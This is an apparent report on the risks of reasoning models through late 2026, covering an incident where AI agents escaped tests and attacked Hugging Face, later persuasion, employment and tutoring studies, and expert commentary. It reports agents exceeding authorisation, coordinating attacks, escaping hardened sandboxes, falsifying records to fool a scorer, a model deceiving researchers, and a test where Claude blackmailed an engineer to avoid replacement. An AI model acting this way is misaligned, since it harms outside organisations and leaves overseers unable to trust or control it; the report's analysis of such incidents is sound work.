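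The new monitoring system was much faster than the response in July. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If everything works, someone should act within about an hour of the monitors detecting an intrusion.

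OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, eight days after publishing its account of the incident. Later that month, it again paused training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company had just disclosed further cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report published by KSL, attributes the pause more specifically to a research model that had exploited a configuration error and briefly gained limited access to the internet.

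On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model misreported its actions and exceeded its authorisation more than GPT-6 Astra did. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. The company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. Beaumont reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar".

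OpenAI had also identified persistence as one of the causes of the Hugging Face incident. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the company had not yet found a reliable way to train models to persist on hard tasks without also making them more willing to break rules. This time, however, it found the problem before release.

The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for a stricter principle, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation. OpenAI described full safety cases as something to work towards. It resumed training three days later, on October 1.

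OpenAI's main change was to train its most advanced models without internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. On October 22, METR and Redwood said they had also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

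Finding these flaws through a deliberate search is much better than learning about them from an attack. But training restarted before outsiders had reported their findings.

By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL. Hugging Face was therefore not the only outside organisation affected. The cases may range from a minor breach of a website's rules to a serious intrusion, so they were not necessarily all as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

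OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after cancelling its predecessor's release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the next day, describes separate protections for models in research, in use by staff and in public release. In July, the company had concentrated its strongest protections on the products it sold. It later found that running a model with the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it during ExploitGym.

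### Anthropic's models did similar things

Other companies reported similar problems. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a Mythos model it was using internally had gained unauthorised access. Booth reported that a researcher learned of this from an email the model sent while the researcher was eating lunch in a park. In late July, Anthropic said that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during testing, according to B360 Nepal's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack*. Meta also reported escapes from test environments.

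AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create false online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These counts are a poor basis for ranking the two companies without the number of tests each model took. But because both companies' models took unauthorised actions, it is hard to blame the Hugging Face incident on something peculiar to OpenAI.

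The companies at first responded differently. In August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause as long as developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that by September 2, Anthropic had revealed that it too had temporarily paused some advanced training.

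Even a model that rarely breaks out of its test environment when tested alone can be dangerous in large numbers. If each of 100 agents independently had a 3% chance of breaking out, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Testing agents one at a time would also miss how they influence one another. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent set up the message board, and hundreds of others then joined an attack that they might never have started alone.

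### Whether restraint worked

There is a good case that voluntary restraint worked. OpenAI disclosed the incident although the law did not require it to, and published embarrassing facts, including the warnings its staff had missed. It let outsiders read the agents' transcripts, stopped valuable training twice and withheld a model weeks before its planned launch. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them strong reasons to avoid delays and bad publicity.

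The cancellation is the best evidence for this view, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before releasing the model. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by cancelling. It sold GPT-6 Astra throughout and released a better model about a month after the planned October launch. Nobody yet knows whether a company would hold back a model for a year, or while a rival was selling a stronger one.

The other reading, that the outcome depended on luck and goodwill, is more convincing for the attack itself. OpenAI's oversight failed at almost every point before July 19. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to do damage or hide from people, and they chose a company that could detect and investigate an attack. Neither was the result of a precaution by OpenAI. Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

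The September escape also weakens the argument that OpenAI had learned from its mistakes by August. Adam Gleave, head of the safety organisation FAR.AI, thought the August measures were "probably enough" for the current generation of agents if OpenAI implemented them well, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Within weeks, a configuration error gave a model internet access. In the same article, Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said, "Pacing buys time, not safety." OpenAI used some of that time to take training offline and search for weaknesses, which is more useful than a pause alone.

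Since July 2026, it has been clear that agents can escape a test, cooperate without permission and attack an unrelated company, and that a leading developer can fail to notice for weeks. But a single case doesn't show how often such things happen. It also doesn't show that the products people use every day would behave this way, because these models ran with fewer safeguards and on tasks that rewarded hacking.

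It is also hard to say how much reasoning training contributed. The agents that caused the most trouble reasoned the longest, but they also had impossible tasks, a way to communicate and training that had rewarded cheating. Nobody has published an experiment that removes these causes one at a time.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one. The next developer to find something similar may be less willing to publish it. OpenAI's transcripts were also unusually easy to learn from because the agents wrote down so much of what they were doing. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, future investigators could have much less to read.

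## Effects on opinion, work and learning

Even without misuse or rule-breaking, reasoning models could influence what people believe, which jobs employers need people for and how students learn. Testers of o1-preview raised the concern that its detailed answers could influence people's beliefs. Researchers have since run large randomized experiments on persuasion and tutoring. The evidence on work comes mostly from surveys and enrolment counts, which are much worse than experiments at showing causes.

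### How well models persuade

In a typical persuasion experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rate their agreement again. A control group, which has no persuasive conversation, accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, for example because people thought about the question twice. If agreement afterwards averages 60 among people who talked to the model and 50 in the control group, the effect is 10 points.

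*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such study, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word model-written message. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, about 40% of the original effect remained.

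Later experiments compared models with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Some returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them.

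| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and response speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The models' advantage therefore seems to come from how much information they can supply, and it might be smaller in a spoken debate, where people don't have to type.

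Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Whether capability and reasoning make models more persuasive

Larger models are somewhat more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing makes it 1.59 points more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.50 points because OpenAI trained them differently after the initial stage. A developer's later training can matter more than a large increase in size.

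Newer models have also become more persuasive than campaign advertisements. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. The models they tested in August 2025 raised support for an immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. A conversation usually takes longer than a short video, so some of the difference may come from the extra time.

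In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The overall estimates are imprecise, but Grok 4 also came last on each of the two issues. Grok 4's developer had reported that the model scored about twice as high as o3 on a difficult test of expert knowledge, so a model's test scores are a poor guide to how persuasive it is.

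None of these experiments was designed to test whether written reasoning itself makes a model more persuasive. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this, but with models trying to persuade other models. On questions with a correct answer, turning reasoning on changed three persuaders' success rates by −8.7, −2.4 and +1.7 percentage points when the other model saw only the final message. Showing the other model the reasoning as well raised success by about 21 points on average, but meaningless filler of the same length worked almost as well, and repeating the conclusion worked better. This suggests that the listening models responded largely to length. People may respond differently.

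### The cost in accuracy

The methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, the instruction that made models most persuasive was to provide facts and evidence. With this instruction, 62% of claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

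False claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that makes more claims probably just makes more mistakes. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so a developer may be able to make a model persuasive without making it unreliable.

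Listeners are poor at detecting these mistakes. In those experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match. This strongly supports the concern that people would trust o1-preview's detailed answers even when they were wrong.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in these experiments were paid to discuss politics with a model. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one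 openly persuasive conversation.

The hidden campaign moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point change could easily be due to chance.

The hidden campaign had a small effect partly because 40% of the people in it never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to bring it up. But even among people who received the arguments because of the campaign, the estimated effect was only 0.068. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a full discussion. Users also rated the modified chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

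This is good evidence that a company could not greatly shift opinion just by giving its chatbot a secret instruction. It is weaker evidence about a company that trains a model to persuade or slants its answers on many subjects at once. Even a small effect could decide a close election if enough people used the chatbot. OpenAI no longer rates persuasion before releasing a model, so outside experiments like these are now especially important.

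### What the figures on work can show

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, according to Gallup. Thirty-two percent used it at least a few times a week, and 16% used it daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that about a quarter of businesses use AI, and more than 60% in computing and publishing, according to the latest US Census Bureau survey. The share of employees can be higher than the share of businesses because a few large companies can employ many of the people who use AI, and employees may use a chatbot even if their company has not adopted one.

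In May, 65% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI told Gallup it had improved their productivity. People often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. The figure excludes everyone whose employer has not introduced AI, and it doesn't show whether employers responded by hiring fewer people.

The evidence on hiring is mixed, since Bengio and colleagues found weaker demand only for some early-career workers. Many people also point to falling university enrolment in computing. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in fall 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). It fell by 18% over two years, which implies that the decline sped up from about 7% in the first year. Graduate enrolment in these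 programmes fell by 27% over the same two years. Undergraduate enrolment across all subjects rose slightly in 2026.

Enrolment counts do not record why students chose another subject, so they cannot confirm the headline's claim that AI is responsible. Fewer international students came to the United States after the government restricted visas and cancelled research funding. Michigan Public (2026) reported that this decline had contributed to the earlier fall in computing enrolment, and that Matthew Holsapple of the Clearinghouse also saw AI as an influence.

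Visa restrictions explain the undergraduate figures less well. According to National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring 2026 Enrollment Trends* (2026), the number of international undergraduates rose by 3.9% that spring, while undergraduate computing enrolment at four-year institutions fell by 8.4%. But other causes are possible. National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026) reports falls in "traditional" computing programmes, so some students may have moved to newer degrees in data science or AI. Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then laid off many workers, which could put students off whether or not AI replaced any workers.

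AI could also reduce enrolment without having taken many jobs, because students choose a degree based on the work they expect to find years later. News stories predicting the end of programming might be enough to deter them. To show that AI has reduced hiring, researchers would need to compare similar employers that adopted it at different times, or occupations that are more and less exposed to it. They would also need to check that hiring in these groups followed similar trends before AI arrived. The concern about early-career jobs is plausible, but the enrolment figures do little to test it, and they cannot separate the effect of reasoning models from that of earlier chatbots.

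### Why tutor trials disagree

Three randomized trials of AI tutors reported very different results in 2026. The last column of the table shows where a student who would otherwise be in the middle of the class would end up, if scores follow a bell curve.

| Trial | How students used the tutor | Effect (standard deviations) | Middle student moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, ages 13 and over | Teacher-led mathematics lessons, in pairs, for eight weeks | +0.26 | 60th percentile |
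| Tennessee, middle schools | Optional help during remedial mathematics, over two school years | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | about 53rd percentile |
| US university | Tutor built into courses | −0.37 | about 36th percentile |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial in Sierra Leone, which involved 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Students used Gemini 2.5 Pro and later Gemini 3.0 Pro, both reasoning models. Teachers planned each lesson, put students in pairs to work with Gemini and led a discussion afterwards. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%.

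The estimated gain equals more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, although an outside company ran the exams. The other classrooms had ordinary lessons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of Gemini from that of working in pairs, using tablets and following a carefully planned lesson.

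*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied how students in Tennessee used Khanmigo, an AI tutor that accompanies Khan Academy's online exercises and videos. Khanmigo avoids giving answers, and students mostly had to ask it for help. The typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

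The Tennessee gains were about what earlier research would predict from the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI. That comparison was not randomized, so the tutor may have helped a little. But even a tutor built on a very capable model cannot do much if students seldom use it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way". Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor to start automatically during practice.

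*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) studied 30 instructors at a US university and found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with access to the tutor than in other sections of the same course. One possible reason is that some students let the tutor do work they needed to practise themselves. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided the harm. These results make the explanation plausible for the university trial but do not establish it.

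University students sometimes do as well or better with AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 science, technology, engineering and mathematics classes. Each instructor designed an AI tool for the class and could change it based on student feedback. In *StudentBench* (2026), students learned as much from AI tutors as from human tutors. The AI tutors planned the lessons, taught by text and set practice problems for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. In both studies, instructors or the AI tutors gave the sessions a structure, as the teachers did in Sierra Leone.

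A tutor's effect also depends on what it replaces. Sierra Leone has a shortage of qualified teachers, especially in rural areas, while many of the Tennessee students without Khanmigo used other mathematics software, so the same tutor could produce a large gain in one place and almost none in the other. The trials also differed in the students' ages, the models and how they measured learning, so they cannot show how much of the difference in results comes from design.

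Students in Sierra Leone who were already good at mathematics gained the most. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a student one standard deviation above average and 0.06 for a student one standard deviation below. If this pattern holds elsewhere, AI tutors could raise average scores while leaving weaker students further behind. The three trials measured achievement during or soon after access, so it remains untested whether students who rely on reasoning models for years become worse at solving problems alone.

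## What commentators, experts and the public have said

People began arguing about the dangers of reasoning models before most of the evidence existed. In September 2024 they had only OpenAI's system card, a few outside tests and their own expectations to go on. The argument has since changed, partly because the models improved and partly because the heads of the AI companies began asking for some of what their critics wanted.

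### The first reactions to o1

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who chairs the International AI Safety Report, responded within days of the release of OpenAI's o1. According to Business Insider's *AI 'godfather' says OpenAI's new model may be able to deceive* (2024), Bengio called the ability to deceive "very dangerous" and wanted much stronger safety tests for o1. He also thought researchers should be more confident that AI would behave as intended before they attempted further big gains in reasoning. He wrote that scientists did not know how to provide that confidence, so regulators had to step in immediately.

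Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024) linked Bengio's call to OpenAI's Medium rating for weapons risk and to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, defended the release as cautious. She pointed out that outside specialists had looked for weaknesses in the model and that it had done better on safety than earlier models. Her answer addressed only the model OpenAI was selling, but Bengio was at least as worried about its successors. Even if OpenAI was right about o1-preview, it could still have lacked a good way to decide when to stop.

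Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, said that o1 already beat PhD scientists most of the time on questions related to bioweapons. He expected such abilities to keep growing, and they did. But answering questions is only part of making a weapon. When novices later used models stronger than o1 in a real laboratory, they were no more likely to complete the core tasks than people with only the internet. OpenAI also said that o1-preview could not help novices, but the tests it published did not clearly establish this.

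### Doubts that the models reason at all

Some researchers at Apple thought people were overestimating the models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 grade-school mathematics problems from a popular test into templates and generated 50 new versions of the set, each with different names and numbers. A model that understands the method should score about the same on every version, but scores varied noticeably, and 21 of the 25 models did better on the original problems than on most of the new versions. One possible reason is that the original problems had leaked into the models' training data.

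In another experiment, the Apple team added a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and got 185. Such remarks lowered o1-preview's score by 17.5%, o1-mini's by 29.1% and the worst-affected model's by 65.7%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data.

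Another Apple paper the following June received more attention. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did better on the medium ones, and both failed completely on the hardest. Near the point of failure, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit.

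Critics soon found problems with the experiment. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, a river-crossing puzzle, had no solution, so failing them revealed nothing about a model's reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that a long puzzle need not be hard, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out. A long answer leaves many chances for a mistake. Eight disks take 255 moves, and a model that gets each move right 99% of the time would finish without a mistake only about 8% of the time.

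"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" also reports a preliminary test in which several models had to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the answers were correct, but the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models could have remembered. Shojaee and colleagues had found that giving models the method did not help them carry it out. These results suggest that the models had trouble with long, exact execution, a real weakness but a narrower one than being unable to reason.

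By December 2026, broad doubt about whether models can reason is very hard to defend. Mirzadeh and colleagues defined reasoning as taking logical steps towards a new goal, and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped find meets that definition. So do attacks on previously unknown software flaws. The narrower findings are still useful, since a model that can be misled by an irrelevant remark may be unreliable in a hospital or an office. But such weaknesses offer little protection against misuse, because an attacker who can check whether an attack works, and try again if it fails, does not need a model that is right every time.

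### Who wants a slowdown

Bengio's concerns shifted from models' capabilities to their apparent inclinations. When he launched a new safety venture in June 2025, he cited a test in which Claude chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced (Fortune, 2025). He called such incidents early warning signs. At that point, these incidents had happened only in experiments, which made them easier to dismiss.

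In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Anthropic was mainly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can follow. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*.

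More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but were not asking any company to slow down yet. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals, so each wants proof that the others are slowing down too.

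Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, on September 12, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for slower development and warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

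ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the international agreements that Amodei proposed, from easiest to hardest. Governments could first ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then agree to test models before release, and finally set a speed limit on models that improve themselves. Amodei argued that a country would lose little of its strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so could make development much safer. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles.

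The comparison shows why the last step is difficult. Satellites can count missile silos, but outsiders cannot see how quickly a company's models are improving. The employees acknowledged in their statement that the tools for pacing development do not exist. Competition with China and the companies' need for profit are further obstacles. President Trump blamed the concerns on "very negative forces" and considered them exaggerated.

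Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wanted the government to deal with OpenAI first. In *Pause OpenAI, now*, Marcus (2026) asked Congress to investigate the company and suggested putting it under outside control, as courts do with some failing businesses. He still thought that good security practice could probably have prevented the Hugging Face attack and that Astra was probably not artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities), but OpenAI's judgement frightened him. The company had released Astra even though its reasoning was harder to monitor, and had reportedly kept quiet for weeks about another incident, in which agents turned a German website into a message board.

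Marcus's case became stronger on September 29. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) cited a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that models were not being monitored properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. This is direct evidence that commercial pressure affected safety decisions. But Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems, so pausing OpenAI alone would have left much of the problem in place, and Marcus himself called it systemic.

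### Rules, checks and slow institutions

Others think the argument about speed distracts from the rules that companies should have to follow. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' comments for journalists, asked several researchers for their reactions. In *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that slowing down "isn't the point" and that the more AI companies talk about it, "the less change we see". Newman-Griffis wanted governments to write enforceable rules.

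Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the cancellation but thought such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying cause, and that companies could capture the outside evaluators meant to check them. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and wanted companies to delay releases until they had dealt with the risks, while research continued.

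The comparison with cars is a little too simple, because regulators know how to test brakes but nobody has an agreed test for whether an agent will stay within its instructions. This is a good objection to a law requiring models to be safe, but a weaker one to rules about how companies work. A government could require companies to monitor their models during tests and report break-ins without first working out how dangerous each model is. Such a rule would have addressed OpenAI's failure in July more directly than a slower pace would have, since the agents ran on a test system that OpenAI did not monitor by default.

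In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want to reform institutions, and call society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

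The figures on work fit this view well, since only about a quarter of US businesses use AI even after two years of rapid progress. Crime fits it less well. An extortion gang can use a new model without a procurement process or staff training, and if a company takes months to make a repair, the gang may have months to attack. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, starts from the same slowness and reaches a more worried conclusion. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If institutions are slow both to use AI and to defend against it, the benefits will arrive gradually while some of the harm comes early. That makes resilience more urgent and strengthens the case for gaining time to build it.

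### An ordinary security failure or a new kind

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Khlaaf has audited safety systems in nuclear plants and once worked for OpenAI as a contractor. Khlaaf told Booth that sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test software, are "notoriously insecure". The agents that attacked Hugging Face could reach a service for downloading software, so OpenAI had never really isolated them. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

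Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, asked what companies should expect from much more powerful models if they cannot contain one of this ability. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to fix the holes its models find but cannot fix everything a creative AI might exploit.

Later events support both Khlaaf and Hobbhahn. The configuration error in September was the kind of mistake Khlaaf had in mind, and OpenAI's eventual decision to train its most advanced models offline was close to what a nuclear engineer would have recommended at the start. But the models' escapes from hardened virtual machines fit Hobbhahn's worry. Ordinary security work would probably have prevented the July attack, but it is much less clear whether it will stop models that find new flaws faster than engineers can repair them.

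Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a user of the social network Bluesky who objected to talk of rogue agents for another reason, arguing that agents have no intentions and that the only intent comes from the person who writes the prompt. This is a reasonable warning against blaming software for its makers' decisions, but it does not make the attack less serious, since nobody at OpenAI wrote a prompt asking the agents to break into Hugging Face.

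### The charge that warnings are marketing

*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (Axios, 2025) reported that OpenAI expected some of o3's successors to reach a high level of biological risk. Axios noted that OpenAI was worried that models without safeguards could help novices, and was not necessarily predicting new types of weapon. This was a narrower claim than Futurism suggested when it accused the company of "bragging" that its models might build brand-new bioweapons. Still, like the later warning about Astra, the announcement also advertised the models' abilities.

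Some people on Bluesky called the Hugging Face attack a marketing stunt. The Platformer columnist, who disclosed having a fiancé at Anthropic, found this ridiculous. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, so OpenAI could not have controlled the story. The columnist took more seriously the idea that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted that this benefit would outweigh the damage from being unable to control them.

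A company can also benefit from a sincere warning. If the leading developers persuade governments to adopt rules that only large companies can afford to follow, smaller rivals suffer most. Barez has raised a similar worry about companies capturing regulation.

A company's warning is more credible when people with nothing to sell reach the same conclusion. Britain's AI Security Institute confirmed the jump in Astra's hacking ability, and Bengio was warning about deception long before Amodei called for a slowdown. A warning is also less likely to be advertising if it costs the company money. OpenAI said in September that it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Warnings about self-improvement are harder to check because almost all the evidence is inside the companies, so the suspicion of self-interest deserves more weight there.

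### What the surveys measured

*The AI expectations gap*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, compared August surveys of the company's staff and US adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve.

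Anthropic's employees have seen models that the public has not, which is a good reason to take their forecasts seriously. But they also chose to work at a company whose value depends on rapid progress, and those who answered the poll may have been the most enthusiastic. Three months after the poll, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but few discoveries in any field are more famous, and the proof makes the staff look closer to the truth.

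The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates from a panel of outsiders in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

These answers do not contradict those of Anthropic's staff, because a model could make a great discovery in chemistry decades before it is better than a top lawyer, a top editor and a top manager. The word "every" makes the institute's question very demanding, since one occupation in which models lag is enough to delay the date. Because of the question's condition, the medians also do not reflect the chance that it does not happen this century. The panel answered in April and May, before the Hugging Face attack and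 most of the year's mathematical results, so some of its members might now give earlier dates.

Neither question was about danger. Someone who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 can think the risks are small, and someone who expects slow progress can still want strict rules. Opinions are most useful as evidence of what people will accept and, when they come from insiders, of what those insiders have seen. The 1,200 signatures show that many employees are worried enough to say so publicly, but not what share of all employees agree with them. Replies to a Bluesky post are not a sample of the public.

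### How the early predictions turned out

In autumn 2024, Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #42* took o1's Medium rating as a sign that a High rating might not be far off, especially for weapons. That prediction and several others can be compared with what had happened by December 2026:

| Who and when | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, September 2024 | Models could get better at cheating on purpose and discreetly | In July 2026 some agents falsified records to fool an automatic scorer |
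| Center for AI Safety, autumn 2024 | A High rating may not be far off | OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a High rating in biology in July 2025 |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Some successors of o3 will reach High in biology | The same rating, a month later |
| Marcus, September 2026 | More than a 50% chance of a major cyber incident attributable to OpenAI within 12 months | Open until September 2027 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months | Six months end in March 2027 |

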